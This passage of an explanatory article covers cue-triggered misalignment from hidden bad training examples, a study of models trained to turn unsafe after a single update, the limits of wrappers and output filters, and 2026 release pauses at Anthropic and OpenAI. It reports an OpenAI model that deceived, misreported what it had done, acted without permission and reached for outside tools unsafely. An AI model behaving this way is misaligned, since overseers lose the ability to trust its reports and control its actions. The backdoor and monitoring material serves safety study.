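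The remedies still did some good. After 10,000 ordinary chats, even with the cue, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect in the teaching experiment. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small and artificial. But they knew what the bad examples looked like, so they could choose effective cues. A developer with a few bad examples hidden in a huge dataset wouldn't know which cues to try.

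A wrapper is easier to deal with than behaviour that training has made conditional on a cue, because the wrapper's owner can switch it off and test the model underneath. An output filter could also catch a harmful answer whatever cue produced it, if the filter classifies the answer as harmful.

However, testing the model with the wrapper off doesn't show how it will behave after its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's answers, however extensively, cannot guarantee that it will stay safe after even one more training step, because two networks can give identical answers to every question but respond differently to the same update.

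Two networks can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same training step. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will output the input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other, say by subtracting 0.01 times the other weight. The first pair becomes 0.99 and 0.99, whose product is about 0.98, so the network hardly changes. The second pair becomes 9.999 and 0, so the network outputs zero for every input. The proof applies the same idea to larger networks, with weights arranged so that the update produces a chosen harmful answer.

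Bakman and colleagues then trained language models to behave well before an update and badly after it. Their altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe responses to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, it gave safe responses to 8.5%. The original model stayed at about 97%. A step on different examples from the same dataset had nearly the same effect, but a step on maths problems left the altered model at 92.3%.

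The researchers had to train this fragility into the models on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces it. Their result shows that testing a model's answers can't rule out the fragility, but it doesn't show that the fragility is common. Filters that stay in place when the model is updated would still check its outputs, although their error rates might change.

### Two release decisions in 2026

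In autumn 2026, Anthropic held back new models because of the layer around its models, while OpenAI did so because of the model itself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), distinguishes the risk that people misuse a model from the risk that developers lose control of it. The risk of misuse depends on the safeguards around the model and how developers test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The classifiers didn't yet meet the standard Amodei thinks more capable models require.

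OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

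The two companies were addressing different dangers, so their decisions don't show that one trusts wrappers and the other doesn't. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had limited internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Separately, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI introduced a new system for catching misbehaviour by its agents, according to Mint.

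A wrapper could have reduced some of Astra's problems. A call to an outside tool is visible, so a wrapper could hold it until the user agrees. Asking for approval too often would make the agent less useful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a similar trade-off in training between staying within a task's limits and giving up too easily. Deception is harder to filter because a false report that the backups are intact can be worded exactly like a true one. To tell them apart, a wrapper would need to check the disk or a reliable log of the agent's actions.
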